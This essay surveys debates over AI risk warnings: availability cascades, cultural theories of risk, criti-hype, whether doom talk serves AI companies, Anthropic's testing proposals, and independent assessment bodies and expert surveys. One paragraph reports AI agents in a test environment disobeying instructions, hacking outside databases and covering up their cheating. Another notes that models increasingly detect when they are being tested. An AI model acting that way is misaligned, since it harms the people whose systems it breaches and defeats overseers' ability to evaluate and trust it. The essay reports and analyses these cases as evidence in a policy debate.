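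True beliefs can also spread by cascade, so a fear that spreads this way is not necessarily mistaken. Kuran and Sunstein say that campaigners often do good by rousing an apathetic public. They propose peer review, cost-benefit analysis and a public database of risks, which would help people check warnings without silencing those who give them.

The availability heuristic can also lead people to overlook dangers. Sunstein notes that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no flood recently. People have no examples to remember of a disaster that has never happened, so they may underestimate it until a critic describes it. AI is a more complicated case because films about murderous machines have made one kind of AI disaster easy for many people to imagine, though it is not necessarily the most likely kind.

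### Choosing what to fear

Some groups are much readier than others to believe a particular warning, and cascades don't explain why. Wildavsky and the anthropologist Mary Douglas argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that this is because groups select the dangers that suit their way of life. Phillips's *Aaron Wildavsky* records him saying, in an interview about the book, that people take or reject risks partly to support the social relations they like and oppose the ones they dislike.

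Wildavsky and Wildavsky describe three outlooks on risk. Egalitarians greatly fear technology because they see it as part of how corporations maintain inequality. People who value hierarchy accept a technology once their experts have certified it, and worry more about crime and other deviance. Competitive individualists see risk as opportunity, but they fear war because it stops trade and leads to conscription. A study comparing people's ratings of these dangers found roughly this pattern.

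If the theory is right, some critics will be bad at telling real dangers from unreal ones. Someone who dislikes large corporations may warn about every product that makes them stronger, whether or not it is dangerous. But the theory applies equally to optimists. An individualist who sees risk as opportunity may dismiss warnings about dangerous and safe products alike, and an investor also has money at stake. Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls Kuran and Sunstein's idea the most important he has encountered in 20 years. He invests in technology companies, so a theory of why the public's fears are mistaken is convenient for him. But people's investments or politics do not make their claims wrong.

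The theory also weakens Sunstein's case for giving more authority to experts insulated from politics. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) criticises *Laws of Fear* from this cultural point of view. According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky, political identity and trust in institutions are among the strongest predictors of how people perceive risk, even for professional risk assessors. Experts insulated from public panic may still share the same blind spots.

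### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument about AI much like Wildavsky's. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades as people learned to use them. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly enough to correct many mistakes along the way. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a technology may break from past technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first.

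Catastrophic misalignment is a scenario in which an advanced AI does enormous harm by acting against its developers' or users' intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. But until then a government had to treat the chance as 2%, so calling a risk speculative is no reason to ignore it. Their stronger point is that nobody has a comparable basis for estimating the risk from AI, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude.

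They therefore favour policies that help no matter who turns out to be right, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against cyberattacks. They oppose nonproliferation, or attempts to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, because it concentrates power and leaves society exposed if the controls fail. They cautiously support releasing open models, which anyone can download and run, but admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The choice between restriction and resilience therefore depends partly on how large the risk is, which they decline to estimate.

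*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, recalls that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The government later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The paper argues that restricting AI models would hold others back for a few months at most, and that governments should instead screen orders for synthetic DNA and protect hospitals and power grids.

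Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have done little to build resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. A government that takes their advice against restrictions may therefore end up with neither restrictions nor resilience. Alarm could help with resilience, and they write in their 2025 essay that it would be good if fear of AI made governments spend more on neglected problems such as pandemic prevention.

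A harder problem for their view is that AI can do damage before anyone adopts it. They expected that a system that broke the law to reach its goals would fail early tests, and that engineers would then redesign it. An essay in the *Breakthrough Journal* describes an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents in a poorly secured test environment disobeyed instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating. The test did reveal the behaviour, but only after the agents had reached other people's systems. Trial and error is safe only while the errors stay small, including those made during testing.

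The essay instead argues that talk of human extinction has diverted time and attention from the more obvious danger of people misusing AI. Its two writers have long been sceptical of environmental predictions of doom, and say they have no special knowledge of AI. They accept that AI could contribute to a catastrophe, but they see little evidence that the agents were acting of their own volition, and point out that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its usual safeguards. The political scientist Ian Bremmer makes a similar complaint in GZERO Media (2026), urging those who predict doom to warn about bioweapons and cyberattacks instead, though he still wants international regulation.

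The *Breakthrough Journal* essay criticises the use of extinction as the standard, citing a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. RAND ruled out nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. It did find it plausible that an AI could cause extinction by secretly producing extremely potent greenhouse gases. The essay asks why an AI that could take over so much industry unnoticed could not also make more warheads. That is a fair question about the scenario, but RAND was studying what could kill everyone, and its answer does not imply that a nuclear war would be tolerable.

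Whether extinction deserves less attention depends on the probabilities. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills a billion people means 10 million expected deaths. A 0.1% chance of one that kills all eight billion means 8 million, without counting future generations. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, the expected deaths fall to 8,000, and giving it less attention seems right. Attention to one danger also doesn't always take attention away from the other. A legislator frightened by talk of extinction may vote to screen DNA orders, which would also hinder ordinary bioterrorists.

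## The case that talk of catastrophe serves the builders

Many sociologists of technology and critics of present harms suspect that warnings of disaster help the builders, whereas Wildavsky and Sunstein treated the people who give such warnings as the builders' opponents. A company that says its product could end civilisation is also saying that the product is extremely powerful, and many investors and governments want powerful technology.

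### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper about regulating AI in the United States, explains it as criticism that both needs hype and feeds it. The critic accepts a builder's inflated claims about what a technology can do, but calls the result harmful instead of good. For example, if a company claims that its headset reads workers' minds and so keeps them happy, a critic might warn, without checking whether the headset can read minds, that employers will use it to control what workers think.

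The paper's example is emotion recognition, software that is supposed to detect what people feel. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. But people don't all express emotions in the same way, so according to the paper, such software will probably never work as its makers claim. A law based on Merkley's fear might stop the police from using it at protests but still let employers reject job applicants whose faces it misread. The law would also support the makers' claim that their product works. According to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel later advised scholars to study harms that people already suffer before studying the latest hyped invention.

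Criti-hype is a serious fault only when the builder's claims are inflated. AI agents have already hacked into other people's databases, so a critic who warns about AI hacking in 2026 isn't repeating an inflated claim. Whether a warning is criti-hype depends on what the technology can do, which critics and builders both have to settle by testing it.

### How threats attract money

Vinsel's complaint overlaps with the sociology of expectations, which studies how beliefs about a technology's future affect who works on it and who pays for it. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) introduced the field to readers of a technology management journal in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Brown and Michael (2003) point out in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, because investors must keep paying for something that has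 not yet shown its worth.

Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe a common cycle. Researchers make a vague promise, and funders who like it give them money and some time to work undisturbed. In return, the funders set more specific requirements. Researchers who produce something convincing, even if it falls well short of the promise, can make a new promise and start again. Borup and Konrad count threats among the expectations that circulate in this way, although they think hopeful ones dominate in most fields.

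Audétat (2022) argues in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* that excitement about AI, most of it gloomy, eventually attracted investment and pushed governments into writing AI strategies. Audétat follows the response to a 2013 estimate by two Oxford researchers that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation. Headlines soon announced that 47% of all jobs *would* be automated by 2034, and Harari forecast that a "useless class" of unemployable people might emerge by 2050. When the Pew Research Center published experts' predictions in 2014 that new jobs would balance the lost ones, almost nobody noticed.

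It is hard to tell how much of that money the talk of catastrophe attracted. Investors may simply have been impressed that neural networks, the technique behind the boom, had begun to translate languages noticeably better.

Some kinds of pessimism are also useless as promotion, because a warning can advertise a product only if it assumes that the product will work. Tutton (2011), in *Promising pessimism*, examined the documents that three biotechnology companies filed with the US financial regulator, and found that they described possible failures and losses alongside the companies' hopes. Telling investors that a drug may not work does not make it look powerful.

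Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applies these ideas to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. He calls the talk about it "deep hype" because its promises lie too far in the future for anyone to check, and he argues that fears sustain attention and investment just as hopes do. One of his examples is Sam Altman, who was helping to create a problem as head of OpenAI while selling a solution to it through Worldcoin, a company he co-founded that offers digital identity for a world full of AI.

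Some of the promises have since become easier to check. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Investors can now judge much of the technology by using it, so there is less for deep hype to explain.

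### Distraction

Writers who say that talk of catastrophe serves the builders may mean that it advertises the builders' products, leads to rules that shut out their rivals, or distracts people from present harms. Each of these could be true without the others. They also concern different decisions, since advertising influences customers and investors, while distraction mainly affects what legislators choose to work on.

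In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI with tobacco to argue that talk of catastrophe is a distraction. In December 1953, the heads of several US cigarette companies met at a New York hotel and decided to respond to evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives have found a new method, which is to talk about harms that might come later. Official lists of AI risks from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that AI executives had signed, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. A few months after that, she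 pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

The order of events is suggestive, but von der Leyen could have wanted a weaker law for other reasons, such as fear that European companies would fall behind. Kayser-Bril has no record of an AI industry meeting like the one in 1953, and thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published by the Intercept, Lennard (2026) argues that talk of extinction is convenient for tech executives whether or not they believe it. She finds it suspicious that several of them called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. An experiment on members of the public found no sign that extinction warnings distract them from present harms, but legislators have crowded timetables and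 may react differently.

### Do the warnings work as advertising?

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies with enormous valuations need to be selling enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a product that could wipe out humanity. On this reasoning, a product that could do that could surely also handle routine work such as answering a customer's emails.

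Some investors in AI are angry about the warnings, though they should welcome them if this argument is right. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and making business harder for the whole industry. Lennard mentions that AI shares fell during the September warnings. Andreessen, another technology investor, dismisses such fears altogether, though he would have reason to encourage them if they helped sales.

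However, a warning can repel voters and still impress corporate customers. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in August, so Amodei's warnings didn't scare its customers away. But they may not have attracted any either, since the same report attributes much of the growth to the company's coding tools, which customers can try for themselves.

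Kayser-Bril notes that the nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors. It had good commercial reasons to do so, because the risk of a meltdown doesn't make a reactor's electricity any better. In AI, by contrast, the danger and the usefulness often come from the same ability. A model that can find weaknesses in a bank's software can also help the bank repair them. A warning about that ability is therefore a better advertisement than a warning about a meltdown, whatever the speaker intended.

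Serazio says that the warnings help sell the technology, "intentional or not", and he includes those of the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over its conduct. Showing that a critic is sincere therefore does little to refute his claim. But the claim is also less damning, because any true warning about a powerful technology makes it sound powerful, and a critic could avoid that only by keeping quiet.

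### Binding rules and who pays for them

The claims about regulation are easier to test, because companies have to say which rules they support. Different motives predict different answers:

| What the company mainly wants | Rules it should support |
|---|---|
| To escape regulation | Voluntary rules, or none |
| To shut out rivals | Binding rules that cost its rivals more |
| To reduce the danger | Binding rules that work, even at its own expense |

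Kayser-Bril's account of 2023 fits the first row, but Amodei's essay does not. Amodei proposes requiring a qualified third party to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If they revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. The testers could be a public agency, like the one that certifies aircraft in the United States, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. Companies would also have to guard their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

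Amodei says Anthropic did not ask for this earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have forced companies to do useless work and missed the real risks. He says this had happened several times with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. The company therefore backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that mainly required disclosure. His explanation is a reasonable answer to Collingridge's dilemma, but a company that wanted to put off expensive rules would say the same thing. Amodei admits to mixed feelings about SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill on catastrophic risks that the governor vetoed in 2024.

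A company can also ask for strict laws at little risk to itself if it expects nobody to pass them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described Anthropic's proposals as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. But Anthropic said it would spend substantial money to support them.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, thinks the second row of the table explains all this. He accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, which means using regulation to protect a company from competition. According to Sacks, Anthropic frightens the government into passing rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. He also predicts that models will wait in long queues for approval while Chinese companies carry on without such queues.

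Amodei replied in August 2026 that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Kahn, who broadly sides with him, points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants even though it regulates them, but he accepts that big chains find the rules easier to follow.

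Suppose, to use invented figures, that the tests cost $50 million for each model. A start-up below the threshold pays nothing. A company with $65 billion in revenue pays less than 0.1% of it, while a challenger with $500 million in revenue that has just trained its first model above the threshold pays 10%. The exemptions would protect small companies only as long as they stayed small, and the heaviest burden would fall on a company that was beginning to catch up. If the threshold stayed fixed while computing power became cheaper, more companies would cross it. A government could remove most of this effect by paying for the tests itself or by charging in proportion to revenue.

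The rules could also favour Anthropic because of how it distributes its models, regardless of its size. It sells access to models that run on computers it controls, so it can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous. A company that lets people download its model cannot take back the copies. A cautious regulator would have good reason to be stricter with companies that release open models, and that would help Anthropic. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models, but his essay does not explain how.

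Only some of the essay's other proposals would clearly benefit Anthropic. Amodei wants democracies to deny advanced chips to their adversaries, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, and he wants medical regulators to prepare for faster approval of drugs developed with AI, which would increase demand for Anthropic's product. But he also suggests that taxes on relevant companies could fund a basic income if AI destroys many jobs, and it is hard to see what Anthropic would gain from that.

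The proposal is weak evidence of its author's motives. Suppose 80% of companies that sincerely feared their own technology would make it, as would 50% of leading companies that only wanted protection from rivals. Someone who initially thought the two motives equally likely should then put the chance of sincerity at about 62%. A company may also have both motives, and a proposal that serves both can't distinguish between them. Better evidence would come from how Anthropic responded to a rule that hurt it more than its competitors, or how it behaved after a regulator blocked one of its models.

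### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*, October 2026), Ball argues that the AI industry itself imposed the story of human extinction on the public. If so, the warnings should come mainly from the industry. Yet Ball names several people outside it, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

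Some of these outsiders want things that no AI company could profit from, such as a halt to AI development, which would leave the companies without their next product. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, analyse a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction. In it, the institute calls for an international effort to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, and complains that AI companies are not taking the problem seriously.

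Outsiders can have interests too, since authors sell books and non-profits need donors. They may also agree partly because they have read and influenced one another for years. Still, the industry did not invent the warning, even if it has since found it useful.

Ball is more persuasive when he complains that journalists rarely ask where the warnings come from and assume that the technology's makers know best. Someone who trains AI models may know a great deal about what they can do but very little about how an army or a hospital would respond to them. That is a reason to check builders' claims about danger as carefully as their claims about benefits. The outside tests Amodei proposed would do some of that checking, whether or not he proposed them for selfish reasons.

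## The case for independent assessment over alarm

Many people who study science policy want independent institutions, which neither sell a technology nor campaign against it, to check the claims of both its builders and its critics. A government that listens to whoever is loudest may hear only two proposals, to allow the technology or to ban it. An independent body can look for other options, work out what each would do, and leave the choice to politicians.

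### Experts who widen the choice

The political scientist Roger Pielke developed this view in his book *The Honest Broker* (2007). His online summary of the book, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, describes four roles that experts can play. Suppose a government is deciding whether to release mosquitoes engineered so that they cannot carry malaria. A *pure scientist* studies mosquito genes and stays out of the debate. A *science arbiter* answers the government's factual questions, such as how far the mosquitoes fly. An *issue advocate* tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option, by arguing for release or for a ban. An *honest broker of policy alternatives* explains the options and may add new ones, such as a trial on a remote island. Pielke compares the broker to a travel website, which lists options without telling people which to choose.

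Pielke thinks democracies need advocates, but he objects to stealth advocacy, in which experts present their preferences as if they followed from the science. In his book's closing chapter, Pielke (2007) warns that when experts line up behind existing political positions, politics overshadows the science. An ecologist who says "the science shows that we must not release them" is a stealth advocate, because science cannot determine how much risk to other species is worth taking to save children from malaria. The same ecologist would be an open advocate if she said "I think the risk to other species is too great." By this standard Harari is an open advocate, since he tells his readers that he will mainly describe dangers.

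Pielke says brokers are sometimes unnecessary because advocacy groups between them cover all the options. Builders and critics often don't, since neither has much reason to propose the island trial. Pielke also says an expert's proper role is very different when a tornado is approaching than when a country is setting its abortion policy. Critics such as Joy believe they are facing the first kind of situation, so a list of options seems to them a waste of time. But other experts doubt the danger is real, and a government needs some way to find out who is right.

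### When nobody knows the odds

An independent body can still mislead a government by sounding too sure. In *Keep it complex* (2010), the science policy researcher Andy Stirling argues that advisers too often treat every gap in knowledge as a measurable risk. He distinguishes four conditions:

| | What people know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | What could happen and how likely it is | Airline accidents |
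| **Uncertainty** | What could happen, but not how likely it is | A new organism spreading in the wild |
| **Ambiguity** | People disagree about which outcomes matter or how to compare them | Genetically modified crops |
| **Ignorance** | Some of the possible outcomes have not occurred to anyone | Damage to the ozone layer from chemicals that seemed harmless |

Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave a tiny range of error or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude. A minister could have used them to support almost any ranking of the technologies.

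He therefore wants advice to be plural and conditional, with advisers setting out several reasonable interpretations and the assumptions behind each. In an example with three options and invented scores for how well society does, nobody can estimate the chance that the technology is dangerous. An option's regret is the gap between its score and the best score in the same column.

| | If it is dangerous | If it is safe | Largest regret |
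|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban it** | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| **Run a small trial** | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| **Allow it freely** | 0 | 100 | 40 |

A government that wants the worst possible outcome to be as mild as it can be should ban the technology, and one that wants a chance at the best possible outcome should allow it freely. A government that wants to minimise its largest possible regret should run the trial. If nobody had thought of the trial, this third government would have allowed the technology freely, so adding an option can change the decision even when nobody learns anything new about the danger. A committee that recommends only one of the three options is also choosing the government's attitude to danger.

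Some evidence suggests that policymakers can work with advice that sets out experts' disagreements. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee publishes its members' disagreements and still sets a rate. Stirling recounts that civil servants told him his map of expert views on genetically modified crops would be "absolutely no use" for making policy, but the minister concerned, Mo Mowlam, liked it. A 2003 British review of the same crops also set out its members' disagreements, which Stirling says helped supporters and opponents work together. However, the review's minutes recorded covert attempts to damage his career, and he wrote in 2010 that nobody had repeated the experiment. Most of this evidence comes from one participant, and a minister who receives several interpretations can still pick the most convenient one.

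Critics have an important role in Stirling's scheme. He points out that dissenters warned about damage to the ozone layer and the possible spread of mad cow disease before any formal assessment listed these as possible risks. An assessor who waits for a danger to appear in the official models may miss it.

### Who frames the question

Sheila Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, argues that methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis often go wrong before any calculation begins, because they concentrate on what experts already know how to measure. Toxicologists, for example, have become very good at testing chemicals one at a time, but people are exposed to many at once, and more precise tests of single chemicals won't show what the mixture does.

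Jasanoff uses "technologies of humility" to mean habits and institutions that help people deal with what they cannot predict. People using them would ask what a technology is for, who will be hurt, who benefits and how anyone can know. The public can help answer these questions. For example, a farm worker may know that people never wear the protective gloves on which a safety calculation depends. But Jasanoff does not think public participation is enough alone, because people may join too late to change anything, or use newly released data to attack each other's positions.

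The International Risk Governance Council, a non-profit organisation that advises policy makers, has turned similar ideas into a procedure. The framework in IRGC (2017) has four main stages, with communication and public involvement throughout. In the mosquito case, *pre-assessment* would settle what the problem is and whose views count. During *appraisal*, scientists would estimate the physical risks, and social scientists would study what people living nearby worry about. In *characterisation and evaluation*, officials would judge the release acceptable, tolerable with safeguards, or intolerable. *Management* would mean choosing a policy, carrying it out and monitoring the results. The council wants different people to be responsible for appraisal and management, so that those who make the decisions do not also control the evidence.

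One of its examples is the North Sea herring fishery, which collapsed in 1975 after regulators ignored signs that stocks were very low. When similar signs appeared in 1995, regulators combined scientific data with the concerns of the fishing industry and quickly imposed quotas. The stock had recovered by 2003 without a closure. This case is encouraging, but the regulators had learned what the signs meant from the earlier collapse, which is impossible with a disaster that can happen only once.

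### Two assessors, one closed and one overtaken

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study new technologies for it, under a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. In 1984 the office published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to serve as a basis for national policy. Congress continued to fund the programme, but members may not have ignored him. A legislator could accept his conclusion and still want a partial defence or a bargaining chip with the Soviet Union, so an assessor's influence is hard to measure.

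Congress closed the office in 1995, after Republicans had won control and promised to cut spending. Critics had complained that its reports took too long to be useful to legislators. Jasanoff mentions the closure as one of several failures to examine who gains and who loses from new technologies. The office's careful neutrality may have made both parties trust it more, but it also left few voters with a strong reason to defend it.

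The nearest equivalent in AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues had full control of the text and made no policy recommendations. Their senior advisers included both Hinton, who warns of catastrophe, and Narayanan, who thinks AI is a normal technology. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies reviewed drafts, but so did civil society groups.

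The report presents worrying evidence without predicting catastrophe. It says that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically. It also says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. Testing has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

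The speed of AI progress is a serious problem for such a report. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were publishing an update between editions. According to the 2026 edition, AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By December 2026, agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

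The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a newer United Nations body that Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, published its first assessment in July 2026. The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the panel's view that institutions for independent assessment "remain embryonic", a gap that proposals for outside audits of AI companies aim to fill. According to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*, its central warning is that safeguards are failing to keep pace with AI, so independent assessors can end up sounding an alarm themselves. Pielke would want them to keep that finding separate from their views on what governments should do about it. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, he accused the UN's climate panel of stealth advocacy.

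### What 272 experts thought

Assessors can also ask many experts for numerical estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with the majority, so it should weaken the cascades that Kuran and Sunstein describe.

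The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of the 24 AI risks they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as usual, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

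If nothing changed, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. These are some of the main figures:

| | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| **AI with dangerous capabilities** | 21.5% | 12% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 21.0% | 12% |
| **Concentration of power** | 18.0% | 11% |
| **Competition between developers or states** | 16.6% | 7% |

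Environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, also stayed above 10% with pragmatic efforts, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

"Catastrophe" here covered either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. An AI-related loss the size of Hurricane Katrina's, which was about $125 billion in 2005, would therefore count. Forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold have produced far lower probabilities. The 24 figures also can't be added together, because the risks overlap and one disaster could count under several headings.

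Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts had no record as forecasters and that people worried about AI may have been keener to take part. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, only 163 completed the survey. Stirling would also object to the averages. If half the experts say 1% and half say 41%, the average is 21%, which none of them believes. The researchers report that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

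For someone choosing a policy, the drop in probability between the two columns may be more useful than the probabilities themselves. If a catastrophe costs $100 billion, lowering its probability by 10 percentage points is worth $10 billion, and any set of measures that achieves this for less is worth its cost. But the researchers didn't specify the measures, and the experts didn't estimate their cost. The survey can help a government decide which risks to examine first, but not what to do about them.

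### Too cautious, or too quiet

Careful assessors may understate dangers. Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and scepticism, and they lose more respect for predicting a disaster that doesn't come than for making a forecast that proves too mild. In 2007, for example, the UN's climate panel projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists could not yet model it well. The panel disclosed this omission, but a reader who remembered only the range would have underestimated the danger.

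This criticism is compatible with Pielke's, since a panel could favour certain policies while understating the physical risk. Understatement would matter most near the threshold for action. In the first section's example, a precaution was worthwhile if the chance of disaster was above 2%. If the evidence supported 3% but a committee understated it as 1%, the government would wrongly reject the precaution. A committee that has to agree on every sentence may drift towards mild claims, but an anonymous survey of volunteers, like the one on AI, may overstate the risk by attracting people who are more worried than their colleagues.

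An accurate assessment is useful only if it is made in time and people pay attention to it. Jasanoff describes a campaign against a technique, patented in 1998, for making crops produce sterile seeds, so that farmers could not replant them. The technique was still years from the market when rumours spread that the agricultural company Monsanto would buy the firm that owned it. A small activist group called it the "Terminator", after the film, and built an international campaign that forced Monsanto to back down. Jasanoff calls this popular technology assessment, in a case where official assessment had fallen short. But the campaign may not have led to the best decision, because sterile seeds might also have helped to stop engineered genes from spreading to other plants, and the frightening nickname was unlikely to encourage people to discuss that benefit.

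Alarm can also make officials stop listening. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, companies and civil society. One said that talk of global catastrophe "scares" senior leaders and strikes them as too far out, and suggested speaking of "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped that within a few years they could tell a general about work on existential risk without looking like a "doomsday prepper". The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts, and the interviews took place in 2019 and 2020, before the current debate about AI, so officials today may react quite differently.

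The same interviews partly support those who want more alarm. Several interviewees thought governments act only after a disaster, and one compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time to think beyond the next thing. Nathan and Hyams suggest that catastrophic language may put officials off but still help make the public aware of the danger, which could be necessary when the obstacle is competition between states. Quiet persuasion also sometimes worked. One interviewee convinced a senior aide to a member of Congress, who had little interest in the subject, and together they changed a few words in a directive. As a result, the government was to spend a significant sum on research into the ethics of one of these risks.

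## Do opposed advocates and dissenters give decision-makers better information?

Governments often have to decide before any independent assessor has reported, so much of what they know about a technology comes from builders who want to sell it and critics who want to restrict it. Courts deliberately use partisans, and nobody expects a defence lawyer to look for proof of the client's guilt, because the prosecutor does that. Harari's division of labour, in which builders praise a technology and scholars warn about it, relies on public debate working in a similar way. But public debate about nanotechnology or AI lacks a trial's rules of evidence and a judge to enforce them.

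### How far builders' evidence leans

Researchers have measured builders' bias most thoroughly in medicine, where companies fund many studies of their own drugs and devices and most trial reports identify the funder. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers on the subject. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers compared more than 8,000 trials.

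Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, since the 95% confidence intervals are 1.17 to 1.37 and 1.19 to 1.51. The evidence on harms, which matter most to critics, is much weaker. Only four papers compared them, and the interval is 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might understate side effects a great deal or not at all.

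Careless methods don't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who is getting the treatment. But a company can still favour its drug in a well-run trial by comparing it with a weak rival. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, so readers can avoid some of the bias by relying on the results instead of the conclusions.

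A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, looked at 409 influential trials that companies at least partly funded. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Those percentages would be high even without bias, because companies tend to pay for large trials only after a product has done well in small ones, and doctors may cite successes more than failures.

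AI companies also test their own products and choose which results to publish, so they have similar incentives. But drug trials follow much more uniform methods than AI research, so nobody can infer the size of the bias in AI research from them.

### Why many critics keep quiet

Many people who could warn about a danger say nothing, even though critics might be expected to exaggerate as much as builders do. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (*Crying wolf*, 2024) found that people are reluctant to warn about unlikely disasters because they expect others to blame them if nothing happens.

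In one of the studies, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus emerging within three years. They could warn of the virus and recommend a $10 billion vaccine, which would save millions of lives if the virus appeared and be wasted if it didn't. Even if the virus killed only a million people, the vaccine would save 50,000 lives on average, at $200,000 each, which most rich countries would consider a bargain. Participants rated how likely they were to give the warning on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.56 for those who would have to give their names and 5.25 for those who could stay anonymous.

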